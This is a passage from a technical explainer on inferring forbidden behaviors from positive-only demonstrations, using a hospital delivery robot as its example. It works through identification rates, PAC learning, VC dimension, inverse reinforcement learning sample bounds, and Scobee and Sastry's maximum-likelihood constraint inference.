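Angluin did not say how quickly the error falls when identification is possible. Kalavasis and colleagues supply this for her setting. They measure the probability that the learner names a wrong set after n demonstrations, and say that it achieves the *rate* R(n) if, for every distribution whose support is a candidate, there are positive constants C and c such that

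probability of a wrong answer ≤ C · R(c·n) for every n.

Their theorem covers every countable collection in which at least two different candidates have a behavior in common. It divides these collections into two classes:

- If the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, then for every function g(n) that grows more slowly than n, some learner achieves the rate e^(−g(n)). No learner achieves a rate faster than e^(−n).
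- If the collection fails Angluin's condition, no learner achieves any rate that tends to zero.

The condition g(n) = o(n) means that g(n) grows more slowly than n, as √n and n/ln n do, so the rate can be arbitrarily close to exponential. For a finite list of candidates, it is exactly exponential. Nothing lies between the two classes, whereas in the corresponding theory of classification even the hardest problems allow some learner whose error shrinks to zero, perhaps very slowly.

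The limit of e^(−n) comes from an argument like the one about the two hospitals. Suppose two candidates share a behavior x, and each has a distribution that gives x probability at least 1/2. With probability at least 2^(−n), all n demonstrations are x, and the learner can't tell which candidate is true, so for one of them it must be wrong at least half the time.

To achieve the rates in the first class, Kalavasis and colleagues start with a learner that succeeds in Gold's game. An endless random sample shows every permitted behavior with probability one, so this learner eventually stops making mistakes. For some number t*, it has made its last mistake by demonstration t* with probability at least 6/7. If we knew t*, we could split n demonstrations into n/t* batches, run a separate copy of the learner on each, and accept the answer that at least 5/7 of the copies give. Each copy is wrong with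 probability at most 1/7. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, then shows that the chance of 2/7 or more of the copies being wrong is at most e^(−2n/(49t*)), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

But t* depends on the unknown distribution, and without feedback on its answers the learner can't estimate it. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore let the batch size f(n) grow slowly with n. Sooner or later f(n) exceeds t*, whatever t* is, and from then on the same argument applies with n/f(n) batches. The growing batches explain why the rate falls slightly short of exponential. (A further step ensures that copies which name the same set under different numbers count as agreeing.)

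In the hospital example, the correct answer can come very late. Suppose the corridor is permitted with p = 0.01, and each copy answers "forbidden" until its batch contains a corridor trip. Then t* is 194. With f(n) = √n, batches reach this size at about 38,000 deliveries. With f(n) = ln n, which gives a faster theoretical rate, they reach it at about 10^84 deliveries. Still with f(n) = ln n, each batch contains only 20 deliveries when the log reaches 485 million, and about 82% of the batches have no corridor trip. The vote is therefore "forbidden", even though the log contains nearly five million corridor trips.

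A sensible program would first discard every candidate inconsistent with the log. The construction is only meant to prove a theorem, but it satisfies the definition of a near-exponential rate because the constant C can be large enough to cover all the mistakes made while the batches are too short.

The second class needs a different argument. Kalavasis and colleagues first strengthen Angluin's result, showing that for some distribution the learner is wrong infinitely often with probability at least 1/3. The error probability could still shrink to zero. If the nth in a series of independent coin tosses comes up heads with probability 1/n, for example, heads appear infinitely often even though 1/n tends to zero. To rule this out, they suppose that on every distribution the error probability eventually stays below some level less than 1/2. Splitting the log into batches of size log n, running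 the learner on each, and taking a majority vote would then reduce the error so fast that its sum over all n is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, this new learner would make only finitely many mistakes, which contradicts the strengthened result. So on some distribution, the error probability keeps returning to 1/2 or close to it.

### Why an exponential rate gives no sample size

Take the hospital's two candidates again. They differ by a single action, the corridor trip, which has occurrence probability p if it is permitted. Angluin's condition holds, so the collection belongs to the favorable class. The learner that answers "forbidden" until it sees a corridor trip is always right if the corridor is forbidden. If it is permitted, the learner is wrong exactly when all n deliveries avoid the corridor, which has probability

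(1 − p)^n = e^(−cn), where c = −ln(1 − p).

The error falls exponentially for every p, with C = 1, but c is almost equal to p when p is small. After 10,000 deliveries, the probability of a wrong answer is about 2 × 10^(−44) if p = 0.01, 37% if p = 0.0001, and 99% if p is one in a million. The theorem holds for the same learner in all three cases.

To choose a sample size, the hospital would need a lower limit on c, and therefore on p. The assumption that the support equals the permitted set requires only p > 0, and the two-hospital example showed that no fixed number of recordings is then enough for every p, whatever the learner.

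The definition of a rate first fixes the distribution and then chooses the constants C and c, so the constants can depend on the distribution. A sample size that holds for every distribution would require a single pair of constants that works for all of them. PAC learning requires this kind of uniform guarantee, but in exchange the answer only has to be approximately right.

If a hospital concludes from "exponential convergence" that a few hundred recordings should be enough, it is assuming a value of p that the theorem doesn't provide.

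### Asking for less than exact identification

A robot that can find some new permitted trajectories may not need to know the whole permitted set. Kalavasis and colleagues study this easier task, called *generation*. Building on work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, they show that for every countable collection, including those that fail Angluin's condition, some algorithm produces a new permitted string with an error probability that falls exponentially. The algorithm favors smaller candidates, so it may leave much of the permitted set unused. If it must also eventually cover the entire set, the task becomes as hard as identification for a broad class of generators, including any that write one token at a time. The robot can therefore eventually avoid forbidden behavior if it accepts false constraints, but how quickly it does so still depends on unknown constants.

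Charikar and colleagues keep the goal of identification but give the learner k guesses at each step, at least one of which must be correct from some point on. Two guesses are enough for the collection with at most one forbidden behavior. The first is always "everything is permitted". The second is that the forbidden behavior is the first behavior on a fixed list that has not yet appeared. In general, if up to n behaviors may be forbidden, the learner needs n + 1 guesses. If any finite number may be forbidden, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

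Their general condition applies Angluin's idea in layers. With two guesses, a smaller candidate inside L may contain L's tell-tale, as long as that candidate has its own tell-tale in the original sense. With k guesses, there can be k such layers. Charikar and colleagues prove that a collection meets the condition exactly when it can be divided into k collections, each identifiable with one guess.

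The dichotomy of rates also holds in this setting. A collection that is identifiable with k guesses has a learner with an exponential rate, and any other collection has no rate. The rate is exactly exponential here because Charikar and colleagues ignore how much computation the answer takes. More guesses therefore move some collections from the second class to the first, but the constants still depend on the distribution. Suppose the forbidden behavior is third on the list and the two before it have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. The second guess is wrong until both have appeared, and after 1,000 demonstrations there is still a 37% chance that the rarer one has not.

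A correct list also doesn't settle what the robot should do. The hospital example has only two candidates, so a learner allowed two guesses can name both and be right from the start without learning anything about the corridor.

Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, drop the assumption that the support equals one of the candidates. That assumption can fail if porters occasionally break the rules or the list omits the true constraint. In this *agnostic* case, the learner looks for the candidate that excludes the smallest share of demonstrations. The learner's error is the share its chosen candidate excludes minus the lowest share possible within the collection.

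How fast this error can fall depends on whether some candidate attains the lowest share. If one does, a learner can achieve the rate e^(−g(n)) for every g(n) = o(n), even for collections that fail Angluin's condition. If the candidates only approach the lowest share, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju construct a collection in which, for every learner and every rate that tends to zero, some distribution keeps the error above a fixed fraction of that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. A finite list always has a best candidate, so the fast rate would apply to the hospital.

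That rate is less useful than it sounds, because the error counts false constraints but not missed ones. If the corridor is forbidden and no porter enters it, "forbidden" and "permitted" both fit every demonstration in the log, so both count as perfect answers. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's algorithm returns a later candidate on its list only if it fits the log better than every earlier one by a set margin. If "permitted" comes first, the algorithm returns it whatever the log contains, since a stricter rule can never fit better. The problem is worse if porters break a real ban once in 1,000 deliveries, because "permitted" is then the only best fit, and the learner converges on the wrong constraint at a near-exponential rate.

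A candidate that permits everything would trivially fit best, so Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju also study *minimal identification*, in which the learner must name a best-fitting candidate that has no smaller best-fitting candidate inside it. They again obtain near-exponential rates, but only if at least one best-fitting candidate has a tell-tale inside the support. Their algorithm waits for a candidate's tell-tale to appear before naming that candidate. In the hospital, the tell-tale is a corridor trip, so the unknown p again determines how long the wait is. They show that the condition on the support matters by constructing a collection in which every candidate has a tell-tale. For each deterministic learner, there is a distribution whose support contains no suitable tell-tale and on which the error probability does not settle below one half.

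## Assumptions that yield a sample size

The convergence theorems give no sample size because porters may use a permitted corridor arbitrarily rarely. A hospital that wants a number can accept a slightly wrong answer, assume that porters take every permitted action with at least some known probability, or obtain a second, unlabeled sample that mixes permitted and forbidden trips.

### Accepting a small error

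In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in which the learner's error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. His learner saw positive and negative examples, though he doubted that anyone would want to describe the distribution of negative examples, such as things that are not elephants. In 1987 Natarajan began the study of PAC learning from positive examples alone.

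*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that carries over directly to constraints. Let D be a probability distribution over all the trips the robot might consider, both permitted and forbidden. The demonstrations are independent draws from the permitted part of D. The learner outputs a set of trips to treat as permitted, and its error is the probability that it misclassifies a new trip drawn from D. A collection of candidate sets is learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a number of demonstrations n(ε, δ) that keeps the error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every candidate and every D. The theorems on rates lacked this uniform guarantee.

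In the hospital example, the learner chooses between two candidates, with and without the service corridor, and answers "forbidden" until it sees a corridor trip. With ε = δ = 0.05, it needs 59 deliveries. If porters use the corridor in at least 5% of deliveries, a log of that length includes a corridor trip with at least 95% probability. If they use it less often, the learner may wrongly forbid it, but its error is then below 5%, which the guarantee allows. The hospital therefore no longer needs to know p.

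### The closure rule

This learner follows the *closure rule*, which outputs the intersection of all candidates consistent with the demonstrations, so it permits a behavior only if every one of those candidates permits it.

Suppose the hospital has a minimum and a maximum speed for taking a trolley through an automatic door, and each delivery supplies one speed. The candidates are all intervals of speeds. If the recorded speeds run from 0.6 to 1.1 meters per second, every consistent interval contains that range. The range is itself a candidate, so it is the closure. The learner therefore permits 0.83 meters per second even if no porter ever drove at exactly that speed.

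To find a sample size, mark off the slowest permitted speeds, with total probability ε/2 among the porters' deliveries, and the fastest, also with probability ε/2. If at least one recorded speed falls in each of these end pieces, the closure covers everything between them and the error is at most ε. All n deliveries miss a given piece with probability (1 − ε/2)^n, so by the union bound it is enough that 2(1 − ε/2)^n ≤ δ, or

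n ≥ ln(2/δ) / −ln(1 − ε/2).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 146 deliveries. An exact calculation for continuously varying speeds reduces it to 93.

If the hospital also sets a minimum and maximum distance from the wall, the candidates become rectangles, and the closure is the smallest rectangle containing all the recorded points. The same argument uses four strips, each of probability ε/4, one along each side, and requires 349 deliveries. With limits on six quantities there are 12 strips, and the requirement rises to 1,313 deliveries. Halving ε roughly doubles these figures in any number of dimensions. The method of drawing balls around observations needed far more data in high dimensions because it assumed almost nothing about the region's shape.

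All of the closure rule's errors are false constraints. The true permitted set is one of the consistent candidates, so the intersection of those candidates contains nothing outside the true set. This holds for every sample size and every distribution, as long as the true set is among the candidates and porters never break the rules. If the hospital also bans a band of speeds in the middle, the true set is not an interval, and the closure may include forbidden speeds.

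### Which collections have a sample size

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the flexibility of a collection of candidates as the largest number of points they can divide into permitted and forbidden in every possible way. Intervals can divide two speeds in all four ways, but no interval includes the slowest and fastest of three speeds while leaving out the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. If the learner sees both permitted and forbidden examples, a collection is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

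A finite VC dimension is not enough with positive examples alone. Suppose the hospital requires heavier loads to travel more slowly, so that the permitted combinations of load and speed lie on one side of an unknown line. These candidates, called half-planes, have VC dimension 3. The closure of a set of points is now their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around them.

The closure rule can fail badly here. If the porters' deliveries fall on 1,000 equally likely combinations along an outward-bulging curve, a log of 100 deliveries contains about 95 distinct ones. Every other point on the curve lies outside the convex hull of those 95, so the rule forbids about 90% of what the porters do. More deliveries don't solve the problem in general, because for any number of deliveries n, there could be 100n points on the curve.

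A more lenient learner, which permits combinations it hasn't seen, can fail by permitting a forbidden one. The true line may cut off just one unseen combination, and D may place half its weight on it. Because that combination is forbidden, it never appears in a demonstration, so the learner permits it and has an error of 50%.

Gereb-Graus characterized the learnable collections in a 1989 thesis. As Ben-David and colleagues state the result, a collection is learnable from positive examples if and only if the collection of all finite intersections of its members has finite VC dimension. The closure rule then learns it from a number of examples roughly proportional to that dimension divided by ε. Rectangles meet this condition because an intersection of rectangles is again a rectangle. Half-planes do not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which can pick out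 any subset of points on a curve. The collection with at most one forbidden behavior, which also fails Angluin's condition, has VC dimension 1, but intersections of its members can forbid any finite set of behaviors, so no finite sample size is enough for it either.

### Rules that must keep a given form

The closure of a half-plane sample is a polygon, but an engineer may need a single straight line to program into a speed controller. A *proper* learner must output one of the original candidates, in this case a half-plane. Natarajan characterized proper learning when the learner must also never miss a constraint. Shvaytser and Kivinen later did the same for learners that may output any set, and bounded the number of examples they need.

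Requiring a proper answer can make even a tiny collection unlearnable. Suppose there are two candidates that both permit the hallway, but one also permits the left side door and the other the right. If porters almost never use a side door, the log contains only hallway trips. The closure rule permits only the hallway and is safe. A proper learner must pick a side door, and for one of the two candidates it will pick the wrong one at least about half the time. If D often includes trips through that wrong door, the error is large.

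The problem shrinks when there are more doors. If each candidate permits the hallway and one of 1,000 doors, a learner that picks a door at random permits any particular forbidden door with probability 0.1%. Ben-David and colleagues turn this idea into a condition called *uniform exterior separability*. It requires that for every η > 0 there is a list length M such that, for any demonstrations, some list of M consistent candidates has at most a fraction η that permit any given behavior outside the closure. They prove that a collection is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension. The result disproves Natarajan's conjecture that the same condition applies to learners that never miss a constraint and learners that occasionally may.

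Their learner picks a candidate from the list at random. The condition limits the expected weight of missed constraints to η, and the finite VC dimension d limits false constraints. About d/ε demonstrations are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) shows that for learners that can't use randomness, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that a certain collection of VC dimension two is learnable. This result applies only to uncountable domains.

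### A floor on the demonstrator's probabilities

The hospital can't tell from a PAC guarantee whether an unseen corridor is forbidden. To infer this, it could assume that porters take each action either never or with at least some minimum probability.

Researchers have worked out such floors for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the demonstrator's reward instead of a constraint. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover every reward that would make the expert's behavior optimal. An optimal expert may choose at random among equally good actions, so recovering these rewards requires knowing which actions the expert ever takes in each state, but not how often. Metelli et al. assume a known constant π_min such that the expert takes each action in each state with probability either zero or at least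 π_min.

The earlier formula for seeing a rare action then applies to observations of the expert in one state, with π_min replacing the unknown p. For π_min = 1% and δ = 0.05, it again gives 299. If an action is still missing after 299 observations, the learner can conclude that the expert never takes it in that state. For any given action that the expert does take there, the learner has at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling it out.

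Metelli and colleagues also prove that a floor is necessary. For an expert whose policy doesn't change over time, a learner that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, an average of at least

S · ln(1/δ) / (4 · −ln(1 − π_min))

observations, where S is the number of states. For a hospital with 50 zones and δ = 0.05, this is 730 observations with a floor of 5%, about 3,700 with a floor of 1%, and about 37,000 with a floor of 0.1%. As the floor approaches zero, the number goes to infinity. The proof compares an expert who always takes the same action with one who, in a single state, takes a second action with probability π_min. It is essentially the comparison of the two hospitals, applied to each state in turn. An algorithm that samples every state equally often matches the dependence on π_min up to logarithmic factors.

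*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses the same kind of minimum to extend its analysis to an optimal expert who acts randomly. This minimum adds a term to the number of samples, because the learner must first find out which actions the expert ever takes.

Metelli and colleagues let the learner place the expert in any state and observe what it does, which recorded demonstrations do not allow. Suppose again that the visitors' lift is out in 5% of deliveries and porters then choose the corridor 10% of the time. A learner that can watch porters specifically when the lift is out needs 29 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing a corridor trip. With ordinary recordings, where p = 0.005, it needs 598. A lower bound on how often porters choose an action in each situation therefore gives a sample size for recordings only if the hospital also knows how often each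 situation arises.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses whole recorded runs, which is closer to the hospital's case. Each state, or state-action pair, that the expert ever visits has some probability of appearing in a run, and the sample size needed to recover the expert's exact support depends on the smallest of these probabilities. The paper shows that this minimum is above zero when runs are long enough, but the hospital would still need to know its value.

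Assuming too high a floor gives false confidence, as a wrong model of the porters did in Horning's setting. If the hospital assumes a floor of 1% but porters use the corridor once in 10,000 deliveries, the corridor will probably not appear in 299 recordings, and the learner will report a ban at a nominal 95% confidence.

Yue and colleagues derive a sample size for learning constraints from a gap in reward instead of a minimum probability. The gap is an action's *reward advantage*, the extra reward the expert would expect from taking it once and then continuing as usual. Their method treats an unused action as forbidden only if its advantage is positive, so a permitted corridor that porters avoid because it is slower doesn't become a false constraint, however rarely they use it.

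Their bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to 1/ε², where ε is now an error in expected cost. It also grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest nonzero advantage. If the smallest nonzero advantage in the building is 5 seconds instead of 50, the bound is about 100 times larger. As in the work of Metelli and colleagues, a sample is an observation of the expert's choice in a state the learner has reached. The method also needs an optimal expert. If porters avoid a permitted short cut out of habit, the method will treat it as forbidden even with unlimited data.

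### A reference sample

The half-plane example defeated every learner because D could place half its weight on a forbidden combination that no demonstration would ever show. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, rule this out by giving the learner a second, unlabeled sample from a *reference distribution* R. The reference may differ from D, but it must satisfy

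D(B) ≤ (1/σ) · R(B)^(1/q)

for every set of behaviors B, where σ (between 0 and 1) and q (at least 1) are known constants. Lee and colleagues call this *smoothness*. It means that anything common under D must also appear with some frequency in the reference sample.

The hospital could get such a sample from a route planner that ignores the rules. If half of the planner's proposals follow D and the rest are arbitrary, then D(B) is at most 2R(B), so σ = 1/2 and q = 1. Any forbidden combination with half of D's weight then makes up at least a quarter of the planner's proposals, so a learner would see it there.

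Under this assumption, Lee and colleagues prove that every collection with finite VC dimension d is learnable, including half-planes. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations, and of reference draws, is

(d + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q).

For half-planes with ε = δ = 0.05, σ = 1/2 and q = 1, the expression is about 9,600. With q = 2, which allows D to differ more from the reference, it exceeds 15 million. These figures show only how the required sample size scales, but they suggest that a poor reference sample greatly increases it. If q = 1 and the reference also puts a lower limit on D(B), the required sample size grows only with d/ε.

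The standard approach in PAC learning, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), picks any candidate that fits the labeled data. It fails with only positive examples because a rule that permits everything fits them perfectly. Lee and colleagues use a procedure they call *Pessimistic-ERM*, whose basic idea is to permit the demonstrations and as little as possible of the reference sample. One round may not be enough, because the reference may give a lot of weight to permitted trips that are rare under D. A candidate could leave those trips out and permit forbidden trips of equal weight instead. The procedure therefore runs in multiple rounds, and its final answer need not be one of the original candidates. Lee and colleagues show that no proper learner, meaning one that must output an original candidate, can succeed in general under smoothness.

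Even with the reference sample, we can't tell whether an unused corridor is forbidden. Suppose the planner proposes the corridor in 10% of trips and no porter ever takes it. A pessimistic learner will forbid it. If the corridor is permitted, its absence from thousands of demonstrations means it has very little weight under D, so forbidding it adds almost nothing to the measured error.

### When the task changes

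A small error under D can become a large one when the robot gets a new job. Suppose the corridor is permitted and porters use it in 1% of deliveries. After the 59 deliveries that guarantee an error of at most 5%, the log has a 55% chance of containing no corridor trip, in which case the closure rule forbids the corridor. Its error on the porters' own deliveries is then 1%, which is within the guarantee. But if the hospital opens a ward beyond the kitchen and half of all permitted trips now need the corridor, the same rule wrongly forbids half of all permitted trips.

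More generally, if no behavior becomes more than w times as common in the new task, an error of ε can grow to at most wε. To keep the new error below 5%, the hospital would have to ask for an error of 0.05/w in the original task. For the two-candidate example, this gives:

| Corridor's share of permitted trips in the new task | Increase over the porters' log (w) | Error from forbidding the corridor | Demonstrations that keep the new error below 5% (95% confidence) |
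|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 59 |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 598 |
| 50% | 50 | 50% | 2,995 |
| 100% | 100 | 100% | 5,990 |

The last column assumes that the engineer knows w but not p. If the new task requires something that porters never had reason to do, w is infinite and no number of recordings is enough.

Lee and colleagues' theorem allows the reference sample to differ from D, but the demonstrations must still come from the permitted part of the same D that determines the error. Recordings of the old task don't meet this condition for the new one, so the theorem doesn't remove this difficulty.

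A new task can make the closure rule more over-conservative but not unsafe, because the rule never permits a forbidden behavior. The randomized proper learner and the pessimistic learner lack this protection, because their error allowance also covers missed constraints. If either permits a forbidden combination of load and speed that has a weight of 1% under D, and the new task makes that combination 50 times as common, half of the trips the robot considers will be forbidden.

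A correct floor on the porters' probabilities is a more robust assumption. With it, the learner can recover exactly which actions porters take in the situations it has observed often enough, and the answer stays correct if some of those actions become more common. But the learner can't tell from recordings which actions porters would take in parts of the building they never enter.

What the learner can reuse also depends on whether it learns an explicit constraint or a correction to the reward that has the same effect. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound on the number of samples needed for the correction is (1 − γ)² times the bound for the constraint, where γ is the *discount factor*, the weight given to a reward one step later. For γ = 0.9, the correction's bound is 100 times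 lower. But a change in the reward or in how the environment responds to actions can cancel the correction, just as a slower long route canceled the penalty of 1.2 on the corridor. They prove that the explicit constraint preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share.

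## Constraints inferred from what the demonstrator should have done

Setting a single minimum probability for all permitted actions means assuming the same minimum for a useful short cut as for a pointless detour. A hospital that knows what its porters are trying to achieve can improve on this by predicting how often they would use a particular corridor if nothing stopped them. The prediction comes from a *nominal model*, which describes how the demonstrator would act if the suspected constraint did not exist. If the nominal model predicts many corridor trips and the log contains none, a ban would explain the difference. If it predicts hardly any, their absence is only weak evidence of a ban.

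### A model of imperfect porters

Real porters don't always take the fastest route, so the model has to allow for poor choices. Scobee and Sastry use the *maximum-entropy model*, which Ziebart and colleagues developed in 2008 for inferring rewards. It gives each possible trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) the probability

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(βR(ξ)) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β describes how closely the demonstrator pursues the reward. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows, the best ones take up nearly all the probability.

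Suppose the reward is minus the number of minutes a delivery takes, and β = 1. When the visitors' lift works, the hallway route takes 5 minutes and the service corridor takes 8. The corridor's share of deliveries is e^(−8) / (e^(−5) + e^(−8)), or 4.7%. When the lift is out, the hallway route takes 10 minutes, and the corridor's share rises to 88%. Each share is the *violation mass*, Φ, of a ban on the corridor, which is the fraction of trajectories under the nominal model that would break the ban.

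If the nominal model is right and the corridor is permitted, Φ equals the corridor's occurrence probability p, so we can compute p from the model, which we could not do from the log alone. Ten deliveries with a working lift have a 62% chance of all avoiding a permitted corridor, while ten without the lift have a chance of less than one in a billion.

### The constraint that removes the most probability

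A constraint C makes some trajectories impossible and leaves the others in the same proportions to one another. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, show that the sum Z then shrinks to Z(1 − Φ), so the probability of every remaining trajectory grows by a factor of 1/(1 − Φ). For N independent demonstrations that all obey C,

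P(log, given C) = P(log, given no constraint) / (1 − Φ)^N.

If any demonstration breaks C, the log has probability zero under C. Scobee and Sastry give all candidate constraints equal prior probability, so the most probable candidate is the one that gives the log the highest probability. By the formula, this is the candidate with the largest Φ among those that no demonstration breaks.

When the lift is out, a ban on the corridor makes each recorded hallway delivery 8.4 times as likely. A ban on a 14-minute route through the courtyard makes it only about 0.2% more likely, because hardly anyone would take that route even if it were allowed.

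A large building has too many routes to list, so Scobee and Sastry calculate Φ in two passes. The first works backward from the end of the run to calculate the probability of each action in each state under the model. The second works forward from the start, using these probabilities to track, for each state, the share of runs that have arrived there and the share that have already broken each candidate constraint. A porter who enters the corridor three times in one delivery counts once. Ziebart's original forward pass would count all three visits, so its total would not be the probability that a run breaks the ban.

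### Why the list of candidates has to be short

Adding to what a constraint forbids never lowers its Φ. Only the demonstrations limit how much the constraint can forbid, so a learner free to choose any set of state-action pairs forbids every pair missing from the log. After one recorded delivery, the learner would permit only the moves in that delivery.

The same bias affects shorter lists whose entries differ in size. If no porter entered the kitchen wing, a ban on the whole wing scores at least as well as a ban on its corridor. Stocking and colleagues advise using candidate regions of equal size, because a larger region can "explain away" more of the demonstrator's imperfect choices.

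Scobee and Sastry use *minimal constraints*, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature, and add them one at a time. The alternatives they consider are listing plausible constraints from knowledge of the system and penalizing constraints for their size. Their test grid has 81 cells, eight moves and two colored features, so there are 91 minimal constraints and more than 10^27 combinations of them.

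A learner that uses minimal constraints can still choose the wrong one. Suppose porters can reach the forbidden service corridor only through a loading bay, which they may enter but have no other reason to visit. Every run that enters the corridor also enters the bay, so a ban on the bay removes at least as much probability as a ban on the corridor. If the learner bans the bay, the corridor's Φ drops to zero, and the learner never adds the real ban. These errors make no difference to the porters' own deliveries, but the robot may later need something from the bay or find another way into the corridor.

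### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with the nominal model and no added constraints.
2. Calculate Φ for each minimal constraint that no demonstration breaks, and pick the largest.
3. Calculate how much this constraint would improve the fit between the model and the demonstrations. Stop if the improvement is no greater than a chosen threshold.
4. Otherwise, add the constraint to the model and go back to step 2.

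The algorithm has to recalculate Φ in each cycle because a ban diverts runs to other routes. Closing the corridor, for example, raises the courtyard's share from 0.2% to 1.8%.

A greedy method can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on the loss. After i steps, the chosen constraints remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee covers only removed probability, and a set that removes more isn't necessarily closer to the true constraint.

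### A stopping rule that ignores the sample size

Scobee and Sastry measure the fit in step 3 by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. Let f(ξ) be the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ, and P(ξ) the probability that the current model gives it. The divergence is

D = Σ f(ξ) · ln( f(ξ) / P(ξ) ),

summed over the demonstrated trajectories. It is zero if the model predicts exactly the observed shares.

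No demonstration breaks the new constraint, so the constraint multiplies every P(ξ) in this sum by 1/(1 − Φ). Each logarithm therefore falls by −ln(1 − Φ). Because the shares f(ξ) add up to one, D falls by the same amount:

reduction in D = −ln(1 − Φ).

The number of demonstrations does not appear in this formula. Scobee and Sastry wanted this, because the probability of a whole log changes with its length even when each demonstration is equally likely. But it means that a threshold of d only sets a minimum for Φ, which must exceed 1 − e^(−d) for the algorithm to add a constraint. For d = 0.1, the value in their main experiments, the minimum is about 9.5%.

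| Φ under the current model | Reduction in divergence | Passes a threshold of 0.1? | Chance that 5 demonstrations avoid a permitted behavior with p = Φ | The same for 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | No | 77% | 0.6% |
| 9% | 0.094 | No | 62% | 0.008% |
| 10% | 0.105 | Yes | 59% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 0.357 | Yes | 17% | below 0.001% |

After five demonstrations, the algorithm may therefore forbid a behavior with Φ = 10%, even though a permitted behavior that common would be absent 59% of the time. Yet it never forbids one with Φ = 9%, even after 1,000 demonstrations, when a permitted behavior that common would be absent with probability of about 10^(−41). The demonstrations affect the result only by preventing the algorithm from forbidding behaviors that appear in them.

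A rule based on the probability of the whole log would compare −N·ln(1 − Φ) with a threshold, so a long log could support a constraint with a small Φ. Stocking and colleagues use N differently, to calculate the probability that the top-ranked constraint exists.

### Tests on a grid and on people

In Scobee and Sastry's simulated test, agents cross a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. They can move in eight directions, and their reward is minus the distance traveled. The true rules forbid certain cells, a move and a colored feature. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm first inferred a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then constraints on cells.

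The algorithm never inferred the ban on moving up and to the left because of its stopping rule. The move was absent from the log, so the ban was eligible, but the algorithm must have rejected it because its Φ was no more than 9.5%. More of the same demonstrations, however many, would not have changed that number.

Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent draws for each setting. They measured the *false positive rate*, the share of inferred constraints that were not real. It fell as they added demonstrations and rose as they lowered the threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the log closely but contained many false constraints.

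The formula accounts for both trends. If Φ equals the true occurrence probability, a permitted behavior that passes a threshold of d is absent from all N demonstrations with probability at most e^(−dN). For d = 0.1, this bound is 61% after five demonstrations and 5% after 30. After 100, the bounds for all 91 candidates add up to only 0.4%. With a threshold of 0.01, the bound for a single behavior after 100 demonstrations is 37%. These figures are optimistic because Φ can differ from the true probability until the model contains all the real constraints, as in the loading bay example.

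Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, repeated the comparison on the same grid with a method that learns a penalty for each step. It produced fewer false positives than Scobee and Sastry's method when demonstrations were few, and about as many when there were more. They convert each penalty into a score between 0 and 1 and forbid steps that score at least 0.6. A step with no penalty scores 0.27, so the score shouldn't be read as the chance that a step is forbidden, although they describe it as a probability.

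The study of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle used a different kind of nominal model, which Scobee and Sastry call a *baseline* model because it describes the system before the constraint existed. They recorded people crossing the empty floor and learned a reward from those walks. They then looked for squares that people would have crossed on the empty floor but avoided once the obstacle was there. A hospital could do the same if it had recordings from before the suspected ban.

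The algorithm missed some of the obstacle's squares. Marking the other squares made visits to these unlikely, so their Φ was too small to pass the threshold. A robot making the same crossing would rarely touch the missed squares, but its map of the obstacle would be incomplete.

The study was so small that chance alone could explain why the algorithm marked three open squares as blocked. If each volunteer had walked once, an open square with p = 10% would have had a 19% chance of remaining unvisited.

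Stocking and colleagues rank the candidate constraints instead of applying a threshold. They simulated a pendulum that had to reach a target with little effort. They divided the possible combinations of angle and speed into 100 equal cells, one of which was forbidden, and treated each cell as a candidate. After nine demonstrations, the forbidden cell was typically among the five ranked most likely. This narrows the search a great deal, but a robot that avoided all five cells would be avoiding at least four that are allowed.

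### When an action can go wrong

The formula for P(ξ) assumes that each action has only one possible result. If a trolley sometimes veers off course, the formula treats the lucky outcomes as though the porter had chosen them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) solves this with *maximum causal entropy*. The demonstrator in this model still chooses actions imperfectly, but bases each choice only on what has happened so far and on the average over what might happen next.

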